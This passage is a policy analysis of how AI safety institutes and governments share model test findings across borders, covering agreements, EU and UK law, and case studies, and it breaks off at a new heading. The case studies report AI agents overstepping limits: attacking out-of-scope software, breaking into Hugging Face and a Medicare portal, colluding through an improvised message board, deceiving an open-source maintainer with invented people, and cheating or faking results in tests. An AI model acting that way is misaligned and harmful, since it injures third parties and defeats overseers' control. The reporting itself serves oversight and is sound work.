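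A press release is weak evidence of what a contract contains, and the renegotiated agreements may still allow CAISI to share findings with allies. Two details in the announcement would make sharing harder. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, so the findings are more likely to be hazardous. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. If officials classify a result, the US government must clear it for release to the foreign recipient, even if the developer has consented.

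### The classified route and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the security agencies a larger role. It directs them to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention foreign governments as recipients.

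The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. An allied government's AI institute might qualify as a trusted partner. It would then receive early access to the model, but the order gives partners no right to the government's findings.

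The confidentiality terms should be in the framework. A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a government briefing. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the nondisclosure terms stop US agencies from briefing allied governments.

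It has also become less clear who would decide what the US institute passes on. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported on the institute under another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), citing unnamed sources, describes a recent request that the institute's officials report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the institute has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Without public summaries, other governments would learn what it finds only through confidential exchange.

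The US Trade Secrets Act binds the institute's staff as well as the FDA's, and NIST's announcements mention no counterpart to the FDA regulation that allows some sharing with foreign regulators. A careful government lawyer would therefore probably want the developer's written permission before sending a report that contained trade secrets to another country.

### The UK's memoranda

The UK has been more open about its memoranda with developers, though the published texts leave much unsettled. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs on its behalf. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides state that they will continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through Anthropic's partnership with AISI. Most of the text covers other matters, such as public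 services and support for startups.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more specific. Google DeepMind is to give AISI priority technical access to its most advanced models and exchange more technical information with AISI about what those models can do. The exchange covers signs that AI progress is accelerating, effects on the economy and emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months. Its only rules on handling information concern data protection, including a requirement for a separate agreement before either side processes personal data for the other.

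Neither memorandum has a clause on keeping test findings confidential or passing them to another government. Both are voluntary and not legally binding, and neither affects any binding agreements. If a developer has restricted what AISI may send abroad, the restriction is probably in a binding agreement. The government does not appear to have published any binding agreements that cover testing before release.

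Australia has taken a similar approach. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April, sets out plans for technical exchanges with "safety and security institutions", including Australia's AI Safety Institute. The two sides do not intend it to have legal effect, and it contains no confidentiality clause. They can make separate arrangements for particular kinds of work.

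Anthropic has published arrangements with institutes in three countries and could send each of them the same information about a model. Similarly, a medicines company can give EMA's report to a foreign regulator. Sharing directly works less well for AI because the developer may not have the complete findings. AISI has said it does not want to reveal its full testing methods to developers, so Anthropic could pass on whatever AISI had told it about a result, but perhaps not the method behind it. The Australian institute would still have to ask AISI for the rest.

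### What governments have agreed with one another

The oldest of the agreements between governments is the UK–US partnership of April 2024. The two governments said their institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. The institutes would also share information across all their activities, in line with national laws, regulations and contracts.

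The partnership's closest reference to developer consent is the word "contracts". If AISI has promised a developer not to share the transcripts of a test, the partnership gives it no right to send them to the US institute. AISI needs no further signature if its contract with the developer already allows it to share them with that institute. The governments' planned joint test would raise fewer of these problems because the model would already be publicly accessible.

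Staff exchanges might offer another way around the limits on sharing, as visits to FDA sometimes do for trade secrets. An official on exchange could in principle read an AI institute's findings on its premises. The governments did not describe the exchanges as serving this purpose, and the official would still need permission under any commitments the host institute had made to the developer.

The UK signed another memorandum with Australia in May 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information and expertise on emerging capabilities and risks and on how best to test AI systems, and they also plan joint research. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time.

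The UK government's announcement, *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*, adds that the institutes will share research findings. This could equally mean the full results of a test on an unreleased model or general research that both institutes would be happy to publish. The Australian overview does not clarify which, and it does not mention confidentiality or the developer's role.

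### The Australia–Canada text

Australia's agreement with Canada is more informative because its full text is public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) includes, among its areas of cooperation, exchanging information on AI "technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations". That wording is broad enough to cover most of an institute's detailed findings.

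The memorandum does not authorize either side to share classified information. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, along with the UK, the US and New Zealand, so they have other channels for classified material. But if an institute classified its most hazardous findings, it would have to share them through those channels, and its technical staff could not send them directly to their counterparts.

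Each government is expected to keep confidential the information the other supplies, subject to its own laws and policies. The usual exceptions are information that is already public, that the recipient already held or lawfully received from someone else without further confidentiality requirements, or that the recipient can prove it developed independently. Information is also exempt if the government that supplied it has agreed in writing to its disclosure.

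That written agreement is the only consent the text mentions, and it comes from a government. The text does not mention the model's developer. If Canada's institute tests an unreleased model by agreement with the developer, whether it may send Australia the transcripts depends on what Canada promised the developer. If Australia then wants to show the transcripts to a third government, it "will seek to provide reasonable notice" to Canada and will tell the recipient that they are confidential, but it has no duty to notify the developer. Under WHO's procedure, by contrast, a relying authority that has to disclose a report must immediately notify both the company and the reference authority.

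The notice clause is also badly drafted. It begins "In such cases", but the clause before it describes no cases of disclosure. The notice clause could apply whenever a government wants to pass information on, or only when national law compels it to. A developer concerned about the difference would want Canada to settle which reading applies in a separate arrangement before any findings left the country.

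The memorandum is weaker than WHO's undertaking in other ways. Australia and Canada did not promise to use findings for a single purpose, to restrict them to staff who need them, or to destroy them afterwards. The memorandum is not legally binding, and the two countries will settle disputes by consultation, without going to a court or third party. Either can leave on six months' notice, after which they would discuss what to do about unfinished matters, presumably including any findings either still held.

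The memorandum allows the two governments to add stricter terms. They may make separate arrangements for exchanging information, and they mention nondisclosure and licensing agreements as ways to handle intellectual property. One of these arrangements or agreements could include a developer's consent. The governments also set a deadline of 180 days after the memorandum took effect to agree a workplan.

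### The international network

Institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US founded an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. They agreed to work towards common practices for testing advanced AI, which could include sharing the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate". The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK and Australia promised in May 2026 to support its work.

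The words "as appropriate" let each member decide what to send and to whom. The founders did not say whether a developer must consent to sharing, and they adopted no common confidentiality terms. Members can therefore use the network to arrange an exchange, but they need permission from another source.

Developers could be wary of one member of the network, the Commission, because it enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine developers that break it. AISI has no such power. A developer that had told AISI about a weakness in confidence might not mind Australia or Canada knowing about it, but might not want the Commission to know. WHO's consent letter deals with this kind of problem by naming each recipient, whereas a general permission to share with "the network" would leave it unresolved.

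### The influence of the developer's own government

None of the published agreements lets the US government veto what American developers show to the UK, but in September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reportedly wanted to be sure that American models were secure before partners received them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

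The administration had changed its mind by mid-October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's spokespersons had yet responded to Reuters. If the report is correct, developers may again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington.

Both decisions were about sharing models, and an institute may already have findings from testing a model before any such request. But a government that can persuade a developer not to share a model could presumably also persuade it not to consent to sharing findings. A consent form does not protect the arrangement against such pressure. In the medicines procedure, the government of the manufacturer's home country has no separate say in whether a report is shared.

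### The EU's AI Act

Unlike the institutes, the European Commission can obtain findings that a developer would rather not share. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes the models behind chatbots. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

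Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. They may request only what is strictly necessary for their tasks. They must also have effective cybersecurity measures and delete the data once they no longer need it. Article 78 is stricter about security than WHO's undertaking.

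The article also contains a route for sending confidential information outside the EU. The Commission and the member states may exchange it with the regulatory authorities of other countries if several conditions hold:

- the exchange is necessary
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements
- the two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement, either bilateral or multilateral
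- the arrangement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality

The developer's consent is not among them, so the rule resembles EMA's practice with unredacted assessment reports. A developer could still go to the EU courts if it believed an exchange had failed to protect its trade secrets.

Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities", but neither AISI nor the US institute regulates anyone. The Commission might read the term broadly enough to include them, or it might insist on a body with legal powers. The parties could settle this in the confidentiality arrangement. Until they do, it is uncertain whether the Commission could use the article to send a detailed evaluation to the institutes that would understand it best.

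Like FDA's confidentiality commitments, the permission does not oblige anyone to share information, and an authority investigating a developer may have good reason to withhold its evidence.

### US states

US state laws give officials a different kind of information, mainly reports that developers write about their own models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

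The office and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They do not need the developer's consent, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Foreign governments are not among the permitted recipients, so the Canadian government would most likely have to get a report about an incident that affected Canada from the US federal government or the developer.

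New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state. At the federal level, a new presidential task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the same Reuters story on British testing. An incident report can warn another government about a problem, but a second institute would need the transcripts and methods to check a test result.

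### UK law

Parliament has not given AISI legal powers to test models, and no statute specifically authorizes or forbids it to send findings abroad. Whether it can do so depends on its agreements with developers and the general law of confidence. English courts can stop someone who received information in confidence from using it in ways the supplier did not authorize. A developer that gave AISI documents solely for testing could therefore object to AISI sending them to another country, even if no written contract covered the point.

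Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can request information that DSIT holds, including what AISI holds, and the department must normally answer within 20 working days. It can withhold information only if an exemption applies, and how the exemptions work varies between parts of AISI's records.

Section 41 protects information that a public body obtained from someone else, if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. Technical documents that a developer sends to AISI should normally qualify. The exemption is absolute, so AISI does not have to weigh confidentiality against the public interest, as most other exemptions require, although the law of confidence has its own public interest defence.

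Section 41 is harder to apply to a score or transcript that AISI's own testers produced, because AISI did not obtain it from the developer, apart from any information in it that the developer supplied. AISI would probably have to argue that publication would harm the developer's commercial interests, or that national security required withholding the result. Both exemptions require AISI to weigh the public interest. It would have a strong case for withholding a working method of defeating a model's safeguards, but a weaker one for withholding an unflattering score on a model that had been on sale for a year.

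The Act also has an exemption for confidential information that the UK obtained from another state. If Canada's institute sent AISI a report, AISI could use this exemption to refuse a request for the report, again after considering the public interest. This gives a foreign institute reasonable protection, but AISI cannot promise complete secrecy. FDA and EMA have the same limitation when they exchange reports.

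Sending findings to another government in confidence is different from releasing them under the British Act, so AISI can share a report with Australia and still rely on the exemptions if a journalist asks for it, provided that Australia keeps it confidential. The Act has no counterpart to the US rule under which FDA might have to release a record to everyone after carelessly disclosing it to a foreign official.

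### Exchanges between companies

Developers have a separate information-sharing agreement that does not include governments. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed it. It covers vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The forum described these categories publicly but did not publish the agreement.

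This agreement is better evidence of willingness to share than any of the memoranda, since the companies are competitors and the information they share includes weaknesses in their own products. But each company chooses what to contribute and can expect useful warnings in return. A government institute may have less to offer, especially if it has few testers of its own. The agreement also covers what the companies know, and gives them no authority over an institute's methods or written findings.

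The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar limitation. Participating companies committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, which will assess whether their controls and monitoring work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the auditor answers to a committee of the company's board and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor. A government that wanted to read an audit would presumably have to ask the company, which could refuse.

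The table lists the terms of the main instruments. "Not stated" means the published text or summary does not address the point.

| Instrument | Holder of the findings | Permitted recipients | Developer's consent required? | Terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute's agreements with developers | US institute | Other US agencies; the 2024 plans also involved the UK institute | Not stated | No, press releases only |
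| US executive order and voluntary framework | US security agencies and other federal bodies | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Not stated | Order yes; framework unpublished as of 10 September 2026 |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, but not any binding agreements on testing |
| UK–US partnership | Either institute | The other institute | Only if a contract or law requires it | Yes |
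| UK–Australia memorandum | Either institute | The other institute | Not stated | Overview only |
| Australia–Canada memorandum | Either government | The other government; possibly third parties after notice | Not stated; the notice goes to the other government | Yes |
| International network | Each member | Other members, "as appropriate" | Not stated | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Commission and national authorities | Non-EU regulators with a confidentiality arrangement | No | Yes |
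| California's 2025 Act (incident reports) | State officials | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | No | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other member companies | Each company decides what to share | Summary only |
| White House accord | Company and its auditor | The company's board committee | Company decides on wider sharing | Yes |

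## What institutes and developers have shared in practice

Most of the agreements between governments leave open whether a developer must consent before an institute shares its findings. Recent tests and incidents give some idea of what happens in practice, because in each case somebody held detailed findings and decided who else could see them. The public record is incomplete, since an institute that confidentially sent transcripts to an ally would have little reason to announce it.

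### Joint tests by the UK and the US

In late 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested two models before release. AISI published posts on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The institutes must have exchanged at least the results in these joint evaluations, but it is less clear whether they also read each other's transcripts.

Cooperation later extended to weaknesses in safeguards. AISI and CAISI helped Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix vulnerabilities in their systems. Both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that both institutes could test the company's systems at various stages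 of development.

This is good evidence that developers will let two governments learn about flaws that could be dangerous if leaked. However, the companies dealt with each government directly and could decide what it saw. They did not have to let one institute forward its findings to a government they had no relationship with, which is what a country without a large institute would need.

### Claude Mythos Preview

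Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. AISI tested the model and published a summary of the results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

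The summary includes the number of attempts and the computing budget for each, so another institute can judge roughly how hard AISI tried. AISI also explained that the model's failure on one simulated industrial network was weak evidence, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office systems it had to get through first. AISI expected the model to do better with a larger budget.

A second institute would still want the transcripts to check for cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. The Mythos summary gives average scores but does not report whether the model cheated in any attempt or, if it did, how AISI scored those attempts.

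AISI also tested whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. It described the testing as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic, so the company evidently agreed to it. Neither report states what Anthropic allowed AISI to send abroad or names a foreign government that received more information than the public did.

The best public evidence of wider sharing is the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which is more general and slightly older. It states that AISI's findings feed into its "day‑to‑day engagement" with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. Such engagement could mean anything from an oral briefing to a full set of transcripts. No government without access to Mythos Preview appears to have confirmed that it received the detailed findings.

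The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began its own tests of the later Mythos 5 in September after months of talks over access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. ENISA's persistence suggests that it did not consider AISI's published results a substitute for testing a model itself, although it may also have wanted to use the model for defensive work.

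### When AISI did not have the model

AISI was in a similar position when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model to test before launch, but had given it to comparable US organizations. TNW had not verified the report, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also relied on the Financial Times. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision.

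If the report is right, American testers held findings on a powerful model that their British counterparts could not examine before release. Sharing detailed findings would have been most useful in exactly this situation. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and that no country could tackle these risks alone. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not say whether AISI had received any American findings. Later that month the Trump administration asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, so US officials may also have been reluctant to send it test results.

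Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity and CAISI was among the US organizations with access, the institute with fewer resources held the findings, whereas in medicines the better-resourced regulator usually does. Even a complete American report might then have lacked results from tests that AISI would have run.

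### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave AISI its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before the public release in early September. It also let AISI test the model without its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block harmful hacking. This case is useful because both OpenAI and AISI published results on whether the model stayed within its instructions.

Two days before the rollout began, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the company's "most aligned model to date". In tests designed to tempt models into attacking the surrounding security infrastructure, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card.

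AISI published its own results on 28 September. In a simulated internet, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

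The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, because the tests differed. But a government that had read only OpenAI's account on 1 September would have concluded that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to overstep its limits, while AISI's results suggested the opposite. Some of the outside evidence was reported earlier than AISI's post may suggest. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's article on the release, written for a software security company, noted that independent tests had revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring.

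AISI's conclusions depended heavily on its transcripts. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission to attack, and an automated message told it to decide for itself. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI also warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation. A second institute could not check either point from the percentages.

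AISI has not said publicly whether it sent the transcripts to other governments or needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. OpenAI presumably learned of the results before publication, since AISI normally works with developers to improve their safeguards.

### The December tests

On 1 December, AISI published its most detailed account of a model's hacking abilities, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). For the tests, it built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

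British officials knew about the results before the public did. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI shared them with the prime minister before his 30 November call for clear limits to keep AI under human control. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the network's design and published its own advice alongside the results. It is not publicly known whether any foreign government also saw them early.

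OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its findings. The company said AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards. A government relying on AISI's public reports would therefore have learned what the model could do without safeguards only after people had been using it for two weeks.

AISI disclosed weaknesses in its test. The test had no human defenders, one important Windows security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes these and several other limitations. The explanation of the error is particularly useful to another institute, which could otherwise have overestimated how well the models would do against a correctly configured network.

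AISI also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". In context, AISI was warning that its tests showed only the minimum the models could do, so the remark is not evidence that it kept results back in a fuller confidential report.

### Tests that need no developer's permission

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test it. An institute does not need the developer's agreement to run such tests or send the results to another government.

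AISI and CAISI used this freedom in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. In a separate study, AISI reported that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

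Even here, developers' consent can matter indirectly. The two institutes need scores for closed American models to find that Kimi K3 trails them. They can probably share everything if they got those scores by testing public versions, but if a developer gave them special access in confidence, they may need its permission to give a third government the underlying results.

Another institute can also repeat the test instead of asking for the results, but it needs the tasks and methods, which belong to the institute that wrote them. Open-weight models are therefore a good starting point for exchanging detailed findings, because governments can test their procedures without first negotiating with a developer.

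Hazardous information remains a problem, however. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous biological data before training. It found that this safeguard worked but might not last if someone trained the model further. AISI does not need a developer's approval to send another government the full experiment, but the details might help someone restore the dangerous abilities. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, a leak could do lasting harm.

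### Outside investigators at OpenAI

The most fully documented case of a developer opening its records involved private researchers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three researchers investigate on its premises for six days over three visits. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

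In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the conditions of their access. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack.

| Material | What the investigators could see | What they could publish |
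|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Analysis and selected messages |
| Transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300, including the models' raw reasoning | No more than 30 raw excerpts of reasoning; others in paraphrase |
| The model behind about 95 percent of the agents | No access to run it | General description, with some details of its training and use removed |
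| OpenAI's computer systems | No direct access, but they could ask for data | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's own report on the attack | Not shown to them before publication | Not applicable |

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the other. The agreement excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the attackers had penetrated its own systems. OpenAI had already described some of the excluded events in a public talk.

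The investigators had expected to spend only two days at OpenAI. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much larger set. They say the extra material greatly strengthened the report. An agreement between governments should allow this kind of follow-up, because a recipient may not know what is missing until it starts reading.

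OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 raw excerpts of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed at most 30 in the public one, citing intellectual property. The investigators negotiated wording to show where OpenAI had made cuts. They stated at the front of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

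This improves on WHO's forms, in which the company itself declares what it has withheld, because people who had read the original could tell readers whether the cuts mattered. But they could not overrule OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They nevertheless stood by their conclusions.

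Some readers were more critical. One argued, in a comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI had editorial control. Another objected to the small team and narrow scope, although a reply pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice when their original access proved insufficient. The criticism of OpenAI's control is fair, but it does not show that OpenAI concealed an important finding. The investigators' statement on redactions is evidence that it did not, at least within the scope of their work.

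Wijk and colleagues do not mention any government that received the private version. A government that wanted it would presumably have to ask OpenAI, and might struggle to use it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The investigators relied on one of OpenAI's own models to analyse them, and found that it made repeated errors. The analysis used an estimated $400,000 in free credits, and OpenAI first had to switch off filters that interfered with the work.

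AI transcripts are closer to raw data than to a medicines assessment report, so an institute with a small staff would also need the first institute's analysis.

Before its staff first visited OpenAI, METR called for outside experts to get broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

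In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That access alone does not give governments any findings. If an embedded evaluator worked on the terms OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation, the company could still stop the evaluator from passing on detailed findings. For governments, the evaluator's right to report to them matters as much as its access to the company.

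### AISI's own incident

AISI had to make similar decisions about disclosure when one of its own tests went wrong. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that some agents in a hacking test had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

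Before publishing, AISI informed GitHub, the platform the agent had used, and worked with it to alert the users the agent had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an outside review by METR. AISI published findings that embarrassed both the developers and itself, and it acknowledges its own mistakes, including its failure to monitor the test as it ran. It does not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI had to approve the report, and it does not mention informing other governments.

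The incident could make a foreign institute more cautious about sending AISI sensitive material, although AISI reported no leak of confidential findings and the agents did not try to break into its other systems. An earlier experiment had also shown that agents can learn more about their surroundings than testers intend. AISI reported in April that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of its research timeline. A confidentiality agreement should therefore cover what the models under test can access, as well as which staff may read the findings.

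### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in late September that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The notice therefore came more than ten weeks after the agent had reached the files. OpenAI had known for between ten days and almost six weeks, and it decided when to tell Australia. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but a preliminary warning would have let the Australian government start its own investigation sooner. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told US authorities or another country's institute first.

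Australia's agreements on AI safety would have helped little. Its memorandum with Canada covers information that the two governments hold, and Canada had received no warning to pass on. Requiring developers to notify an affected government promptly after discovering an intrusion could have shortened the second part of the delay, but not the weeks before August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

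## Would AI developers agree, and on what terms?

No AI developer appears to have said publicly whether it would let an institute send detailed findings to other governments. Any answer must therefore be inferred mainly from incentives, with support from a few public statements, and deserves less weight than WHO's registration figures. Most developers would probably agree to a narrow request, such as sharing results on a released model with two or three allied institutes. But they have much less reason to accept a standing arrangement like WHO's. A medicine manufacturer that consents gets faster entry to a market, and most countries can't offer AI developers a comparable reward.

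### What a developer could gain

The US government's unpublished testing framework offers AI developers no clear reward. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had disclosed neither the testing metrics nor when companies would begin using the framework, so developers cannot plan to earn a faster release by following it.

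For AI developers, the closest equivalent to what WHO offers manufacturers would be fewer repeated tests. The AI Security Institute estimated that a quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that its deepest testing can take several weeks. It also asks for a version of the model without safeguards and for regular discussions with the developer's own testers. If ten institutes asked for all this before every release, a developer might be glad to let one of them share its report with the other nine instead. Fewer outsiders would then handle the version without safeguards.

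A developer can already avoid most repeat tests by declining them, so sharing a report to avoid them matters only to a developer that wants good relations with several governments or faces an authority with legal powers, such as the European Commission. The recipients would also have to promise not to repeat tests the report already covers. Companies in WHO's pilot complained that some regulators received the reports and still demanded their own tests.

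Public procurement is more promising. A government can make sharing a condition of buying, without creating an approval system for everyone else. For example, a health ministry that wanted a model to summarize patient records could accept bids only if its national institute may read the existing test reports. The bidder would often be a cloud company or software reseller rather than the developer, so the rule would also need to require a letter of consent from the developer. WHO requires a similar letter for medicines. If the local applicant does not hold the original approval, the company that does must confirm in writing that it agrees to the procedure. Small countries would have little leverage, since their contracts may be worth less to a developer than the secrets in the report, but several of them could buy together.

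A developer also loses less by consenting if the law already requires disclosure. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents. Anthropic had just informed the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Aydogan (2026) relayed the news from Axios in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* and noted that the task force had specified no penalties. But a duty to report to Washington gives a developer no reason to share findings with Canada. EU law creates a better incentive because the Commission can order its own evaluation, and a developer might prefer to release AISI's report if that would satisfy the Commission.

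Incidents give developers another reason to accept outside scrutiny. OpenAI let in outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, it also asked US policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. The company seems to see some value in a credible government tester, at least in the United States. But this incentive probably fades as public attention moves on. It also favours sharing findings that show the developer has fixed the problem.

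Of these candidates, procurement comes closest to the bargain in medicines, because the recipient must make a decision and the developer wants a particular outcome. The others would help mainly with developers already inclined to cooperate.

### Why a developer might refuse

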